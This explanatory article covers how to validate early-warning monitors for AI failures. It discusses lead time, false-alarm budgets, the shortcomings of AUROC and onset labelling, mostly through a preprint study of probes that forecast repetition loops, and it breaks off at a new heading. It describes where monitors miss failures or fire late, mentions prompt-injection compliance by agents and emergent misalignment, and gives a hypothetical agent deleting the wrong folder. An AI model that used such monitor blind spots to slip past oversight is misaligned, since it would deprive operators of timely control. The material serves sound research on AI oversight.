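# Early-warning monitors for AI failures: how to validate lead time and false-alarm rates

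## What is an early-warning monitor?

An early-warning monitor is a program that watches an AI system while it runs and raises an alarm before the system misbehaves, so that a person or another program can stop or redirect the run in time. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) notes that developers of the most capable language models already run separate classifiers beside them to flag unsafe requests and responses. Those classifiers judge existing text, which is easier than predicting a failure. Much of the evidence on whether monitors can predict failures consists of preprints from 2026.

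A language model sometimes gets stuck in a repetition loop, writing the same phrase over and over until it reaches the limit on response length. Suppose a loop begins at token 1,000 of a response (a token is a word or a piece of one). That point is the onset of the failure. Monitor A first raises an alarm at token 700, monitor B at token 980 and monitor C at token 1,150. The lead time is the onset minus the first alarm, so A has a lead of 300 tokens, B has 20, and C has minus 150. All three detected the loop, but C did so only after it had begun. B's 20 tokens last about a second, which is long enough for software to intervene but not for a human reader.

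The numbers here are invented, but *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar picture and uses it to separate three tasks. Response classification gives one verdict on the finished response. Failure detection checks, at each token, whether the failure is already under way. Early warning predicts whether the failure is about to begin, which the paper defines as within the next 256 tokens.

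A late alarm can still help, as Monitor C's would save the operator almost 3,000 tokens of useless text. But if the failure were deleting a database or writing instructions for making a poison, an alarm 150 tokens into it would be much less useful than one that came before it.

### What a monitor can read

Much of the recent work reads a model's activations. As a language model processes a token, it represents it as a long list of numbers and revises that list in layer after layer; these intermediate lists are the activations. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on them. They collect activations from cases that failed and cases that did not, then fit one weight to each number so that the weighted sum comes out high for failures. In symbols, the score at token t is

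s(t) = σ(w · h(t) + b),

where h(t) is the list of activations, w and b are the fitted weights and offset, and σ squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. The model has to compute h(t) anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing to run, whereas a second language model that reads the text adds delay and expense. A probe can even run before the model has written anything. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, trained probes on the activations for the prompt alone and proposed them as early-warning systems; fewer than 500 training examples were often enough. Such a probe gives one prediction per prompt, though, and can't tell anyone when in the response the trouble will start.

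Other monitors don't need access to the model's internals. Some count repeated phrases in the output. Others estimate the model's confidence by measuring how spread out its probabilities for the next token are at each step. *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly* (2026) reports that instability in these probabilities predicts failed reasoning. However, an early peak in instability more often preceded a recovery, while a late peak more often preceded a wrong answer, so the same reading can mean different things at different times. Monitors for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as a browser or a code runner, can also use the record of tool calls and their results. For a system in daily use, an operator can track whether people have begun to send it inputs unlike those used in testing.

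### Four timescales

Whether an alarm counts as early depends on how fast the failure develops. The repetition loop develops over the tokens of a single response, so an alarm can realistically only trigger an automatic reaction.

As an agent works through a task, *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) records the action, the tool, its arguments and its result at each step. After each step, a small neural network estimates the probability that the run will end in failure within some number of further steps, called the warning horizon. The horizon sets how far ahead the monitor has to predict, but doesn't determine how much time an alarm will actually give. In the paper's worked example, the alarm comes at step 13 of a run that ends in failure at step 20. The alarm comes seven steps before the run ends, but the agent may have made its fatal mistake at step 5 or at step 18. The training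 labels don't show when the mistake happened, because they record only whether each run succeeded in the end.

During a training run, the worry is that training damages the model in a way that the usual measures miss. *Mechanism-Driven Monitors for Preemptive Detection of LLM Training Instability* (2026) reports that after a numerical fault, training can go on for thousands of steps while the standard measures still look normal. Training can also damage the model's behaviour. A model trained further on narrow data, such as harmful medical advice, may start to recommend dangerous things on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for this. Every ten training steps, the monitor runs 115 neutral prompts through the model, averages its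 activations, and measures how far the average has moved along seven directions that represent traits such as honesty, sycophancy and power-seeking. A statistical model turns the seven numbers into a predicted share of misaligned answers, and a prediction above 6% raises the alarm. In 20 of 24 dangerous runs, the alarm came at or before the checkpoint (a copy of the model saved at regular intervals) where measured behaviour crossed into the dangerous range. This is a generous standard for early warning, because an alarm at the same checkpoint gives no lead time.

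The longest timescale is days of deployment. Monitors on this timescale look for drift, a gradual change relative to some reference period. *Agent Drift* (2026) proposes an index with twelve components, including how similar an agent's answers to equivalent questions remain from one time window to the next and whether the agent still picks the same tools. *The Geometric Canary* compares ways of measuring drift in a model's internal representations, and reports that its own measure gave earlier warning in 73% of models, with a false-alarm rate one sixth that of a rival method. Drift has no obvious first day, whereas two careful readers can usually agree on roughly which token a loop starts at.

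### Scores, thresholds and alarms

A monitor on any timescale consists of a score that a program computes while the system runs, a threshold, and a rule for raising an alarm. The simplest rule raises an alarm the first time the score reaches the threshold. A stricter rule requires several high scores in a row.

Suppose an engineer tests a monitor on 200 runs, of which 100 fail and 100 stay healthy. The monitor raises an alarm in 80 of the failing runs and 5 of the healthy ones. These results fit in a four-cell table called a confusion matrix.

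| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 failing runs | 80 true alarms | 20 misses |
| 100 healthy runs | 5 false alarms | 95 correct silences |

The detection rate is the share of failing runs that raise an alarm, here 80%. Many papers call it recall or the true-positive rate. The false-alarm rate is the share of healthy runs that raise an alarm, here 5%. Precision is the share of alarms that come from failing runs, here 80 of 85, or 94%. The detection rate and the false-alarm rate each come from a single row of the table, but precision uses both rows, so it depends on how many runs of each kind the engineer included. Precision is high here partly because half the runs are failures. Where failures are rare, the same monitor's precision can be far below 94%.

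Lowering the threshold catches more failures but also causes more false alarms, so no single setting is correct. A sensible operator first decides what false-alarm rate is tolerable (the false-alarm budget), then uses data separate from the final test to pick the lowest threshold that stays within it.

The four cells don't show when each alarm came. If 50 of the 80 true alarms came before the onset, those 50 were early warnings and the other 30 were detections. The early-warning rate is then 50% of all failing runs, or 62.5% of the failing runs that raised an alarm. De Negri and colleagues report the second rate, which makes a monitor that misses many failures look better, so they read it together with the detection rate.

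### What AUROC leaves out

Papers on monitors most often report a single number, the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area under it has a simple meaning, which is the probability that a randomly chosen failing case scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting half:

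AUROC = P(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ P(S⁺ = S⁻).

Here S⁺ is the score of the failing case and S⁻ is the score of the healthy case. With 100 failing and 100 healthy cases, there are 10,000 possible pairs. If the failing case scores higher in 9,500 of them and lower in the rest, the AUROC is 0.95. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average.

AUROC is a good measure of how well a score ranks cases, but it doesn't set the threshold a monitor needs to raise alarms. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested a monitor that predicted whether an agent would obey malicious instructions planted in a tool's output. It reached an AUROC of 0.92, but at the threshold Gao had locked for a 5% false-alarm budget, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. This can happen when a few healthy cases have the highest scores. They barely lower the AUROC, which averages over thousands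 of pairs of cases, but they push the threshold above the failures' scores. This is one result by a single author, and 38 cases fell short of the minimum of 40 that Gao had set in advance, so it is better evidence that a monitor with a high AUROC can miss every failure than of how often this happens.

AUROC also ignores time. Researchers commonly score a whole response by the highest score at any token in it. Monitors A, B and C could all peak deep inside the loop and so have identical AUROCs, even though their first alarms are 450 tokens apart. De Negri and colleagues found that even a rule that fires only when a response hits the length limit, too late to warn of anything, reached an AUROC of about 0.999.

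### The claim under test

Early warning depends on the empirical claim that some measurable change, inside the system or in its statistics, precedes the visible failure. Ecologists have long worked with a version of this claim. An ecosystem near a tipping point recovers more slowly from shocks, so its fluctuations grow larger and last longer. *Prospects for acoustically monitoring ecosystem tipping points* (2025) describes these as the classic warning signals and adds that they can appear for unrelated reasons. For example, a once-in-a-century drought increases the variance whether or not a collapse is coming.

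There is some direct evidence for the claim in language models. Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, studied loops in models that reason at length before they answer. They grouped the sentences of a looping response by the model's internal state and found that the states began to cycle through the same few groups while the wording still varied, before word-for-word repetition began. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) describes several similar examples, in which the activations moved toward the region typical of loops during the first occurrence of the repeated phrase, before a detector marked the onset at the second occurrence. De Negri and colleagues put the onset at the first occurrence, so under their rule the same movement would come after the onset and would not count as an early warning.

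By contrast, *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* (Fomin, David and LeVi) reported negative results for all three methods it tested across three model families. Going by the title, a probe may detect that the model is in a risky situation without predicting what the model will do.

A similar problem occurs in medicine. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) cites an early version of a widely known sepsis model, whose AUROC was 0.62 on predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. It dropped to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when the evaluators removed predictions that followed the first sign of treatment planning. The model may have been relying on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. An updated version's performance hardly changed in a similar test, so not every model has this fault, and testing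 is needed to find out which ones do.

Some proposals skip the test. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in AI* (2026) suggests that a model's internal states drift apart before errors surface, but calls this a hypothesis and says the link to actual errors may turn out to be weak. *Silent Collapse in Recursive Learning Systems* (2026), which covers models that learn repeatedly from their own output, defines precursors as internal changes that emerge before performance visibly degrades. This definition assumes the order of events, so it isn't evidence that the changes come first. We would want to know how often the same internal changes occur without a collapse following.

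A valid claim of early warning therefore has to show four things:

1. The alarm comes before the onset, under a rule for the onset that the researchers fixed without looking at the alarms.
2. It comes early enough for someone or something to act on it. Twenty tokens may do for an automatic stop, and a person reviewing an agent's work may need several minutes.
3. The false alarms are affordable at the threshold the operator will really use, given how many healthy cases the monitor will see and what each interruption costs.
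4. All of this holds on data that played no part in building the monitor or setting its threshold. In Gao's study, thresholds meant to give 10% false alarms gave between 18.7% and 20.0% on the test cases.

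## How is lead time measured?

Lead time is how long before the onset of a failure a monitor raises its first alarm, so it depends on when researchers decide the failure began. Suppose a user asks an agent to free some disk space. At step 20, the agent's activations start to resemble those of earlier runs that went wrong. At step 30, it writes a script that would delete the wrong folder. The monitor raises its first alarm at step 32, the agent runs the script at step 34, and the run ends at step 50. The alarm is 12 steps late if the failure began with the first internal change, and 2 steps late if it began with the first bad action. It is 2 steps early relative to the first harm and 18 steps early relative to the end of the run. All four figures are correct, so readers can interpret a lead time only if the researchers say which onset they used.

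### Choosing the reference point

The first internal change is the hardest reference point to use because researchers cannot observe it directly and have to infer it from a measurement of the activations. If the monitor relies on the same measurement, its alarm will coincide with the inferred change by construction.

Lead time is easiest to measure from the alarm to the end of the run, because the end is already in the log. *PrefixGuard* measures it this way. But any alarm during a run comes before the run ends, so this lead time can't be negative, even when the alarm comes long after the damage.

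It is usually best to measure lead time up to the first bad token or action, because a positive lead then means that someone could have stopped the failure before any of it happened. De Negri and colleagues follow this rule for repetition loops, and note that marking the failure at a later point would make every alarm look earlier.

Lead time can reasonably be measured to the first harm instead of the first bad token when a model's output is checked before it takes effect. *SentGuard* (2026) describes a monitor that checks each sentence of a response while the language model writes the next one. The user sees only the sentences that pass. An alarm on the last word of an unsafe sentence comes after the first bad token but still keeps the sentence from the user. The same would be true of an agent whose scripts need approval before they run.

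Counting only a monitor's early predictions can change how well it appears to perform. The sepsis model described earlier did poorly on this measure, but De Negri and colleagues note that its AUROC was 0.87 over all its predictions.

### How annotators fix an onset

Some fields rely on expert judgement to date the onset of an event. In *The seizure prediction characteristic* (Winterhalder, Maiwald and colleagues, 2003), certified specialists marked the first unambiguous seizure pattern in each electrical recording from inside the skulls of people with epilepsy. Other fields use a formula. *Using digital traces to build prospective and real-time county-level early warning systems* (Stolerman, Clemente and colleagues, 2022) dated a COVID-19 outbreak from the first week with at least a 95% probability that each case was causing more than one new case on average. A formula gives the same answer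 every time, but the 95% threshold is still a choice, and a stricter one would tend to date the onset later and lengthen the lead times.

Sometimes the records don't include the event to be predicted. In *Event-Based Early Warning of Vineyard Disease Risk from Environmental Time Series*, Dimitrovski, Kitanovski and colleagues (2026) wanted to predict mildew, but their labels came from records of fungicide treatment. A successful warning therefore predicts when a grower will spray, which may depend more on the calendar than on the disease.

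Researchers usually use one language model to annotate another's output. De Negri and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 each response that had hit the length limit, along with its prompt, and asked whether the response had degenerated into a loop. For each loop, Claude quoted the words where it began, and a program located the quotation in the response. The instructions had to distinguish loops from useful repetition, such as a brute-force search that tries 41, then 42, then 43. One of four human reviewers then checked each verdict in the test data.

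The reviewers agreed with 97% to 99% of the judge's verdicts that a response had looped, but agreed less often on where the loop began. They kept the judge's onset in 92% of the confirmed loops for one model, 87% for another and 74% for the third, Apertus. For the first two models, 97% of the judge's onsets were within 64 tokens of the reviewer's. For Apertus, 13 of 139 onsets were off by at least 256 tokens, and in ten of those the judge had placed the onset 380 to 1,250 tokens too late. Errors this large exceed the study's typical lead time. On the two models with mostly early alarms, the median first alarm came 137 to 232 tokens before the onset.

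Marking the onset of a loop too late makes a monitor look better than it is, because alarms raised inside the loop then count as warnings. When the researchers replaced the judge's onsets with human ones, the Apertus probes flagged a smaller share of the 256 tokens before the onset. The share fell by up to 5 percentage points on familiar kinds of prompts and up to 12 on unfamiliar ones.

Even these agreement figures may be too high. The reviewers saw the judge's onset and its reasons before giving their own, which could have biased them towards the judge's answer. Only one person read each response, so nobody knows how often two people would agree. In a better test, two annotators would mark onsets separately, and lead times would be calculated from each annotator's onsets.

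### Five runs

Here is an invented test of a monitor on five failed runs of 100 steps each. The last column is for an operator who takes five steps to respond to an alarm.

| Run | Onset | First alarm | Lead | From alarm to end of run | Lead left after response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 30 | +10 | 70 | +5 |
| 2 | 25 | 24 | +1 | 76 | −4 |
| 3 | 60 | 66 | −6 | 34 | −11 |
| 4 | 50 | none | none | none | none |
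| 5 | 80 | 20 | +60 | 80 | +55 |

The median lead over the four runs with an alarm is 5.5 steps and the mean is 16.25. Run 5 accounts for most of the difference, and without it the mean would be less than 2. If we measure back from the end of the run instead of the start of the failure, the median is 73 steps. One of the alarms came after the failure had begun and another came one step before it, but a reader who saw only the 73-step median would think the operator had plenty of time.

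Neither average includes run 4, where the monitor missed the failure, so a monitor can improve its average by missing more failures. If this monitor had also raised no alarm in run 3, its median lead would have risen from 5.5 to 10. One remedy is to rank a miss below every measured lead, which gives a median of +1 over all five runs.

The monitor warned of three of the five failures. But the warning in run 2 came only one step ahead, so an operator who takes five steps to respond could have prevented only two. If a second team placed every onset eight steps later, perhaps because it dates onset from the first harm, the same monitor's median lead would rise to 13.5 steps. The late alarm in run 3 would also count as a warning, giving the monitor four successes out of five.

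A paper should report the whole distribution of lead times rather than a single average, along with the number of late alarms, the number of misses, and how many warnings had a lead longer than the response time. Stolerman and colleagues come close to this. They counted an alarm as early if it came up to six weeks before an outbreak and late if it came up to two weeks after, and they counted same-date alarms, missed outbreaks and false alarms separately. They also plotted the alarms week by week. Their combined method gave early warnings of 213 of 367 outbreaks and late warnings of 37.

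### What the warning horizon adds

Run 5 has the longest lead in the table, but the monitor may have either picked up an early sign of trouble at step 20 or raised a false alarm in a run that happened to fail much later. Which one it was depends on the warning horizon. With a horizon of 20 steps, the alarm predicted a failure by step 40. Run 5 was still healthy at that point, so the alarm counts as false.

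The prediction horizon doesn't determine the lead time. In a single-author preprint, *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences*, Singh (2026) trained models to predict whether a share price would enter a phase of unusual acceleration within 5, 10 or 20 trading days. At a threshold fixed in advance, the system caught 42.5% of these episodes, with a median lead of 6.5 days.

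A long horizon doesn't guarantee long leads, because a model can do fairly well at a long-range task by recognising signs that appear only at the last moment. One way to check is to withhold the most recent data. Yi and Seo (2026), in *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions*, looked for signals that precede ice on South Korean roads. Growing fluctuations in the road's friction predicted icing with an AUROC of 0.679 when the data ran up to the onset. When the data stopped 12 hours earlier, the AUROC fell to 0.543, close to chance, so the signal was little help to anyone who needed half a day's notice.

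### Seizures and lucky guesses

Epilepsy researchers faced these problems more than twenty years ago. Several groups claimed to predict seizures at least 20 minutes ahead, mostly on the basis of short recordings from just before seizures, with too little data from ordinary hours to count false alarms. Winterhalder and colleagues proposed a standard way to test such claims, which they called the seizure prediction characteristic. It reports the share of seizures a method predicts as a function of three quantities:

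- The maximum false-alarm rate is the number of false alarms per hour that the patient can tolerate.
- The prediction horizon is the minimum time between the alarm and the seizure. Despite its name, it is an allowance for reacting. An implanted device may need only a few seconds, while a patient who has to get out of a swimming pool needs at least tens of seconds.
- The occurrence period is the stretch of time after the prediction horizon in which the seizure should happen.

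An alarm is correct only if the seizure comes after the prediction horizon has passed and before the occurrence period ends. The warning horizon, as used so far, is the sum of these two periods.

We apply this rule to the five runs with a prediction horizon of 5 steps and an occurrence period of 20 steps. Run 1 passes because the alarm at step 30 predicts a failure between steps 35 and 55, and the onset is at step 40. Run 2 fails because the alarm came too late to use, and run 5 fails because it came far too early. Only one of the monitor's three apparent warnings therefore counts as a success.

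The rule also makes it possible to calculate how well a monitor would do by luck. Imagine a predictor that ignores the patient and raises alarms at random, at an average rate of λ per hour. In a short interval Δ, the probability of no alarm is about 1 − λΔ. An occurrence period of length T contains T/Δ such intervals, so the probability of no alarm in any of them is (1 − λΔ)^(T/Δ), which approaches exp(−λT) as the intervals shrink. The random predictor therefore "predicts" a seizure with probability

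P = 1 − exp(−λT).

At 0.15 false alarms an hour and an occurrence period of 30 minutes, λT is 0.075 and P, the chance that random alarms succeed, is about 7%. That baseline is easy to beat, but it rises quickly with more false alarms or a longer period. At one false alarm an hour and a period of 50 minutes, random alarms succeed 57% of the time. Alarms at regular intervals succeed 83% of the time, because two of them never fall in the same period.

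Winterhalder and colleagues tried their test on an existing method, using 582 hours of recordings from 21 patients with 88 seizures. With a 30-minute occurrence period and a prediction horizon of 5 seconds, the method predicted 21% of seizures at one false alarm a day and 42% at 3.6 a day. Both results were better than chance, which would give about 2% and 7%. But when the occurrence period was lengthened beyond 36 minutes, the method improved no faster than a random predictor, so the extra successes were not evidence of skill. Later studies have kept the framework. *Removing artefacts and periodically retraining improve performance of neural network-based seizure prediction* reports that there is no consensus on the best occurrence period, though most searches for it end up between 30 and 60 minutes.

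Luck matters more when there are few failures to test on. *A Generative Model to Synthesize EEG Data for Epileptic Seizure Prediction* extends the formula to the probability of predicting at least n of N seizures by chance. For four seizures, the probability of predicting at least one is 1 − (1 − P)⁴. With P at 7%, this is about 26%, so one correct prediction for a patient with four seizures is weak evidence.

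The same comparison works for language models. De Negri and colleagues considered a monitor that flags tokens at random, at a rate that raises an alarm in about 5% of healthy responses. They calculated that 17% to 34% of its first alarms on looping responses would still come before the onset, depending on the model.

Random alarms are only the weakest baseline. Stolerman and colleagues also tested a naive rule that raised an alarm whenever COVID-19 cases were higher than the week before. The rule gave early warning of 337 of the 367 outbreaks, far more than their combined method, but it raised 617 false alarms, compared with 114 for the combined method. In the vineyard study, a baseline that used only the month predicted six of the eight test events, and the best models predicted seven. If an AI system's failures tend to happen at a predictable point, such as late in long tasks, a monitor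 should have to outperform a baseline that uses only timing, as well as random alarms.

### When one failure sets off many alarms

Most monitors compute a new score every token or every few seconds, so the score can cross the threshold dozens of times before a single failure. Evaluators normally merge these crossings into one alarm episode. Suppose that in run 5 the score is high at steps 20–24, 27, and 61–70. A rule that merges high scores no more than five steps apart gives two episodes, starting at steps 20 and 61. With the same 5-step prediction horizon and 20-step occurrence period as before, the first episode is a false alarm and the second is a correct warning, 19 steps before the failure at step 80. Recording only the first alarm would give a lead time of 60 steps.

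In seizure research, the merging rule usually follows from the prediction. An alarm means that a seizure may come within a certain period, so a second alarm during that period adds nothing. Winterhalder and colleagues silence the method after each alarm until both the prediction horizon and the occurrence period are over. This also makes a limit on false alarms easier to meet. If the limit is one false alarm an hour and each alarm silences the method for half an hour, the method can raise false alarms in only half of the recording, so its designers can lower the threshold and still stay within the limit. *Epileptic Seizure Prediction Using CSP and LDA for Scalp EEG Signals* addresses this by also measuring how much time a patient spends waiting for a seizure that never comes.

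Other rules require several high scores before raising an alarm. *An effective fusion model for seizure prediction* scores the recording every 30 seconds and requires 8 high scores out of 10, or about four minutes of suspicious activity. Such rules reduce false alarms but shorten lead time, and the alarm has to be dated from when the rule is satisfied. Monitor B in the first example crossed its threshold at token 980, 20 tokens before the loop. If it required 16 high scores in a row, its alarm would come at token 995 at the earliest, 5 tokens before the loop.

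The failures themselves may need merging too. A share price can move in and out of the state that Singh wants to predict, so he joins stretches separated by no more than two days and drops any that last less than five. Dimitrovski and colleagues count a new event only after a minimum gap without disease, and found that changing this gap changed their results. Such rules depend on later data, since nobody knows on the first day of an episode whether it will last for five. That's acceptable for dating an onset afterwards, but an alarm rule that needed later data couldn't run live.

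### What counts as early for harmful text

Several published monitors check a response as the model generates it and can cut it off when it turns harmful. Their developers use different measures of how early a monitor acts.

*From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) measures how much of a response the monitor reads before it stops the model. On average it reads the first 18% of the tokens, and it catches over 80% of harmful responses within the first 30%. The harmful responses in the dataset average about 416 words, so 18% is roughly 75 words. Whether this is early depends on where the harm starts. If the first harmful sentence opens the response, the user has already read 75 words, but if it starts at word 200, the monitor has given 125 words of warning. The paper's measure of timeliness doesn't use the dataset's rough labels for where the harm is. A language model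 marked the harmful sentences, and a program labelled every noun, verb and adjective in them as harmful. The monitor also stops a response only after judging a set number of tokens to be harmful, up to ten in the tests, so by design it can let some harmful text through.

In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) built StreamGuard, a monitor that forecasts harm. They took unfinished responses, had four language models write four continuations each, and scored how harmful the results were. They then trained StreamGuard to predict the average score from the unfinished text alone, so it should react to "To build a bomb, first you must" before any instructions appear.

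Kavumba and colleagues tested a monitor's timing on 813 unsafe responses in which annotators had marked the sentence where the harm begins. An alarm counts as on time if it comes by the end of that sentence. They reasonably argue that the start of the sentence would be the wrong onset, because such sentences often open with harmless words. But under this rule, an alarm before the sentence counts the same as one near its last word, when the user may have read most of the harmful content. In 91% of the responses, the marked sentence is the first one, so there is no earlier text to base a warning on.

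StreamGuard flagged 92.6% of the responses on time and 2.5% late, and missed 4.9%. The rival monitor from the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which classifies each token as safe, unsafe or controversial, flagged 89.9% on time and 2.2% late, and missed 7.9%. StreamGuard's advantage comes entirely from missing fewer failures, since it was late slightly more often. These figures are therefore evidence of better detection but not much evidence of better forecasting.

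According to De Negri and colleagues, the Qwen3Guard developers' own timing test counts an alarm as a hit only if it falls inside the first unsafe sentence, and lists earlier alarms separately without giving credit for them. This rule makes sense for a detector, since text before the unsafe sentence is still safe, but it treats a successful forecast as a mistake. *NExT-Guard* (2026) ignores timing in its evaluation and counts a response as flagged if the monitor fires at any point.

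The table shows how each rule would treat the same three alarms. The last row applies De Negri and colleagues' rule for loops to harmful text. The onset is then the first unsafe token, which in this example comes in the first half of the sentence.

| Rule | Alarm before the first unsafe sentence | Alarm near the end of it | Alarm after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | caught, with share of text read | caught, with share of text read | caught, with share of text read |
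| Kavumba and colleagues | on time | on time | late |
| *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* | no credit | hit | no hit |
| *NExT-Guard* | caught | caught | caught |
| De Negri and colleagues | early warning | detection | detection |

Only the last rule distinguishes a warning from a quick detection and credits the warning. A test using it would also need responses with enough safe text before the harm for a warning to be possible, and harmless responses to measure false alarms. The Qwen3Guard timing test has no harmless responses, so it would not penalize a monitor that raised an alarm on every response.

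## Does the alarm predict the failure or only recognise it?

An alarm can come before a failure without predicting it. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm at token 700 of a response that begins to loop at token 1,000. The lead time is 300 tokens, whatever triggered the alarm. The monitor may have detected a precursor, if the model's activations started to move towards a loop at around token 700. But it may only have recognised a hard mathematics problem of a kind that often sends this model into loops, in which case it might have fired at the same point even if the loop had been 3,000 tokens away. It may also have responded to the length of the response, since a response still running at token 700 is more likely to end in a loop than one that has already finished. Or information about the outcome may have leaked into the data the monitor reads.

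The study of repetition loops by De Negri and colleagues contains enough detail to start telling these explanations apart.

### The PREWARN study

De Negri and colleagues call their test PREWARN, short for pre-onset warning evaluation. It takes a monitor that scores every token, a set of responses with marked onsets, and an error rate that the operator is willing to accept. It has three steps:

1. Set the threshold on validation data. For loops, the chosen error rate is a false-alarm budget β. With N healthy responses, of which A(τ) raise an alarm at threshold τ, the test uses the lowest τ for which A(τ) ≤ βN.
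2. Run the monitor with that threshold on the test responses and record every token that reaches it.
3. Compare the alarms with the onsets. This gives the detection rate, the early-warning rate among flagged loops, and the median lead. It also gives the share of tokens flagged in the 256 before the onset, and the share flagged earlier than that.

The researchers tried this on three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Apertus, Llama 3.1 and Mistral. Each model wrote ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts from seven sources, with a limit of 4,096 tokens per response. Two of the sources, competitive programming and medical reasoning, were not used to train the probes or set their thresholds. Loops were rare, occurring in about 1% or less of test responses on those two sources and 3% to 9% on the other five. Human reviewers checked the loop onsets in the test data.

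The probes learned to give a high score starting 256 tokens before the onset. The simplest ones, called frozen probes, read the model's activations exactly as it computes them. The table gives their results at a 5% false-alarm budget.

| | Apertus | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loops in the test, familiar sources | 116 | 284 | 315 |
| Loops flagged at any time | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Flagged loops with the first alarm before onset | 66% | 59% | 26% |
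| Same, for random alarms | 25% | 34% | 17% |
| Median lead in tokens | 172 | 137 | −108 |
| Loops in the test, unfamiliar sources | 24 | 133 | 129 |
| Flagged loops with the first alarm before onset | 46% | 20% | 12% |
| Same, for random alarms | 22% | 14% | 20% |

On familiar sources, the probes warned of most loops in Apertus and Llama before they began. In Mistral, they typically recognised a loop only after it had started, 108 tokens in. The comparison with random alarms understates the probes' advantage because it covers only flagged loops, and random alarms flagged about a third of loops. Across all loops, random alarms came before the loop in 6% to 10% of cases, compared with 26% to 66% for the probes.

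The AUROC would have shown very little of this. It was above 0.99 for all three frozen probes, and about 0.999 for the token-limit rule described earlier. To see how much monitors with the same AUROC can differ in advance warning, De Negri and colleagues altered the scores of several Apertus probes. In one version they kept the highest score in each response, which usually lay deep inside the loop, and set all the others to the minimum. In another they shuffled each response's scores into random order. Neither change affects the AUROC, which here depends only on the highest score in each response. But the first version gave advance warning of 1% to 2% of the loops it flagged, and the shuffled version gave advance warning of 95% or 96%. Nobody could deploy the shuffled version, because shuffling moves scores from inside the loop to before it.

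AUROC is also a poor guide for choosing between probes. The researchers ranked 27 Apertus probes by their AUROC on validation data, and again by the share of the 256 tokens before the onset that each flagged in the test. The two rankings agreed only weakly, with a Kendall's τ of 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. When the validation ranking also used the share of pre-onset tokens flagged, its agreement with the test ranking rose to 0.94.

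The results on unfamiliar sources were weaker, and on Mistral the frozen probe came first less often than random alarms did. However, the thresholds had also become stricter in effect, with healthy responses to the new prompts raising false alarms only about 0.3% of the time, against a budget of 5%. With a 1% budget on familiar sources, the same probes came first in 43%, 18% and 8% of flagged loops, close to the results on unfamiliar ones. Part of the drop may therefore come from a threshold that no longer fits. An operator might recover some of it by setting a new threshold on the new kind of prompt, though the study did not try this.

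The results also varied by type of prompt, which the averages don't show. On Llama, the frozen probe came first in 67% of flagged loops on one set of mathematics problems and in only 26% on instruction-following prompts.

De Negri and colleagues list several other limitations. A response that loops for a while and then ends by itself counts as healthy, so the reported false-alarm rates may be too high. They did not check whether the probes can distinguish a harmful loop from repetition the prompt asked for. They chose their training method by comparing 26 variants on loops alone, so other failures may need a different method, or something other than a linear probe. They also did not test whether stopping or redirecting a response at the alarm would prevent the loop. The study is a preprint and covers only three fairly small models.

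### Which response will fail, and when

A monitor can predict a good deal about a response without any information about timing. The probes in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* read only the prompt and predicted whether the model would decline to answer, break a required format or give a low-confidence answer. They made a prediction only when their confidence passed a threshold, which the researchers set on separate data to give at least 90% accuracy.

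On a set of malicious and harmless requests, the probes made predictions for 83% of prompts. On two sets of answerable and unanswerable questions, they made predictions for 44% and 15%. Over 90% of these predictions were correct. Low-confidence answers were harder to predict, and the probes typically made predictions for only about 4% of those prompts. They also did somewhat worse on longer responses, and they couldn't predict whether the model would get a multiple-choice question wrong.

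If an engineer turns such a probe into a token-level monitor by repeating its score at every token, the monitor raises its first alarm at token 1 or not at all. Every loop it flags then counts as an early warning with the longest possible lead. The monitor can therefore have an early-warning rate of 100% even though its score contains no information about when a loop will start.

One probe that De Negri and colleagues trained in PREWARN apparently picked out the responses that would loop, but its score didn't indicate when the loops would start. It was an adapted probe, which adds small trainable parts to a copy of the model's layers so that a linear probe can read them more easily. This takes extra computation because the text has to pass through those layers twice. On Apertus's 24 loops from unfamiliar sources, the probe warned of every loop, with a median lead of 632 tokens and false alarms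 in only 0.2% of healthy responses. It flagged 92% of the 256 tokens before the loop began, but it also flagged 92% of the tokens before those.

Sorting responses by risk like this is useful because an operator who knows early that a response will probably loop can send the prompt to another model or start again with different settings. But the operator can't tell how much good text is still to come, so stopping at the first alarm may throw away a correct answer.

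The difference can be written as two probabilities. A monitor that sorts by risk estimates

P(failure at some point | information at token t),

while a monitor that forecasts timing estimates

P(onset within the next W tokens | no onset yet, information at token t).

A forecast of when a failure will start should rise as the onset approaches, but an estimate of the overall risk can stay flat. A simple check is to compare the score at a token just before the onset with the score at a much earlier token in the same response, and count how often the later score is higher across responses. If ties count as half, a constant score gives 50%. Differences between prompts can't account for a higher figure, because both tokens in each comparison follow the same prompt.

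The frozen probes on Apertus and Llama pass a rougher version of this check. On familiar sources, the Apertus probe flagged 19% of the 256 tokens before a loop began and 6% of earlier tokens. The Llama probe flagged 9% and 3%. The Mistral probe flagged 3% and 5%, so it gave no sign that a loop was approaching. Adapting the probes more than doubled the share of tokens flagged just before a loop, but raised the share of loops whose first alarm came before the loop by only 4 to 6 percentage points. Many of the extra flags came long before the loop.

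### When the answer leaks into the data

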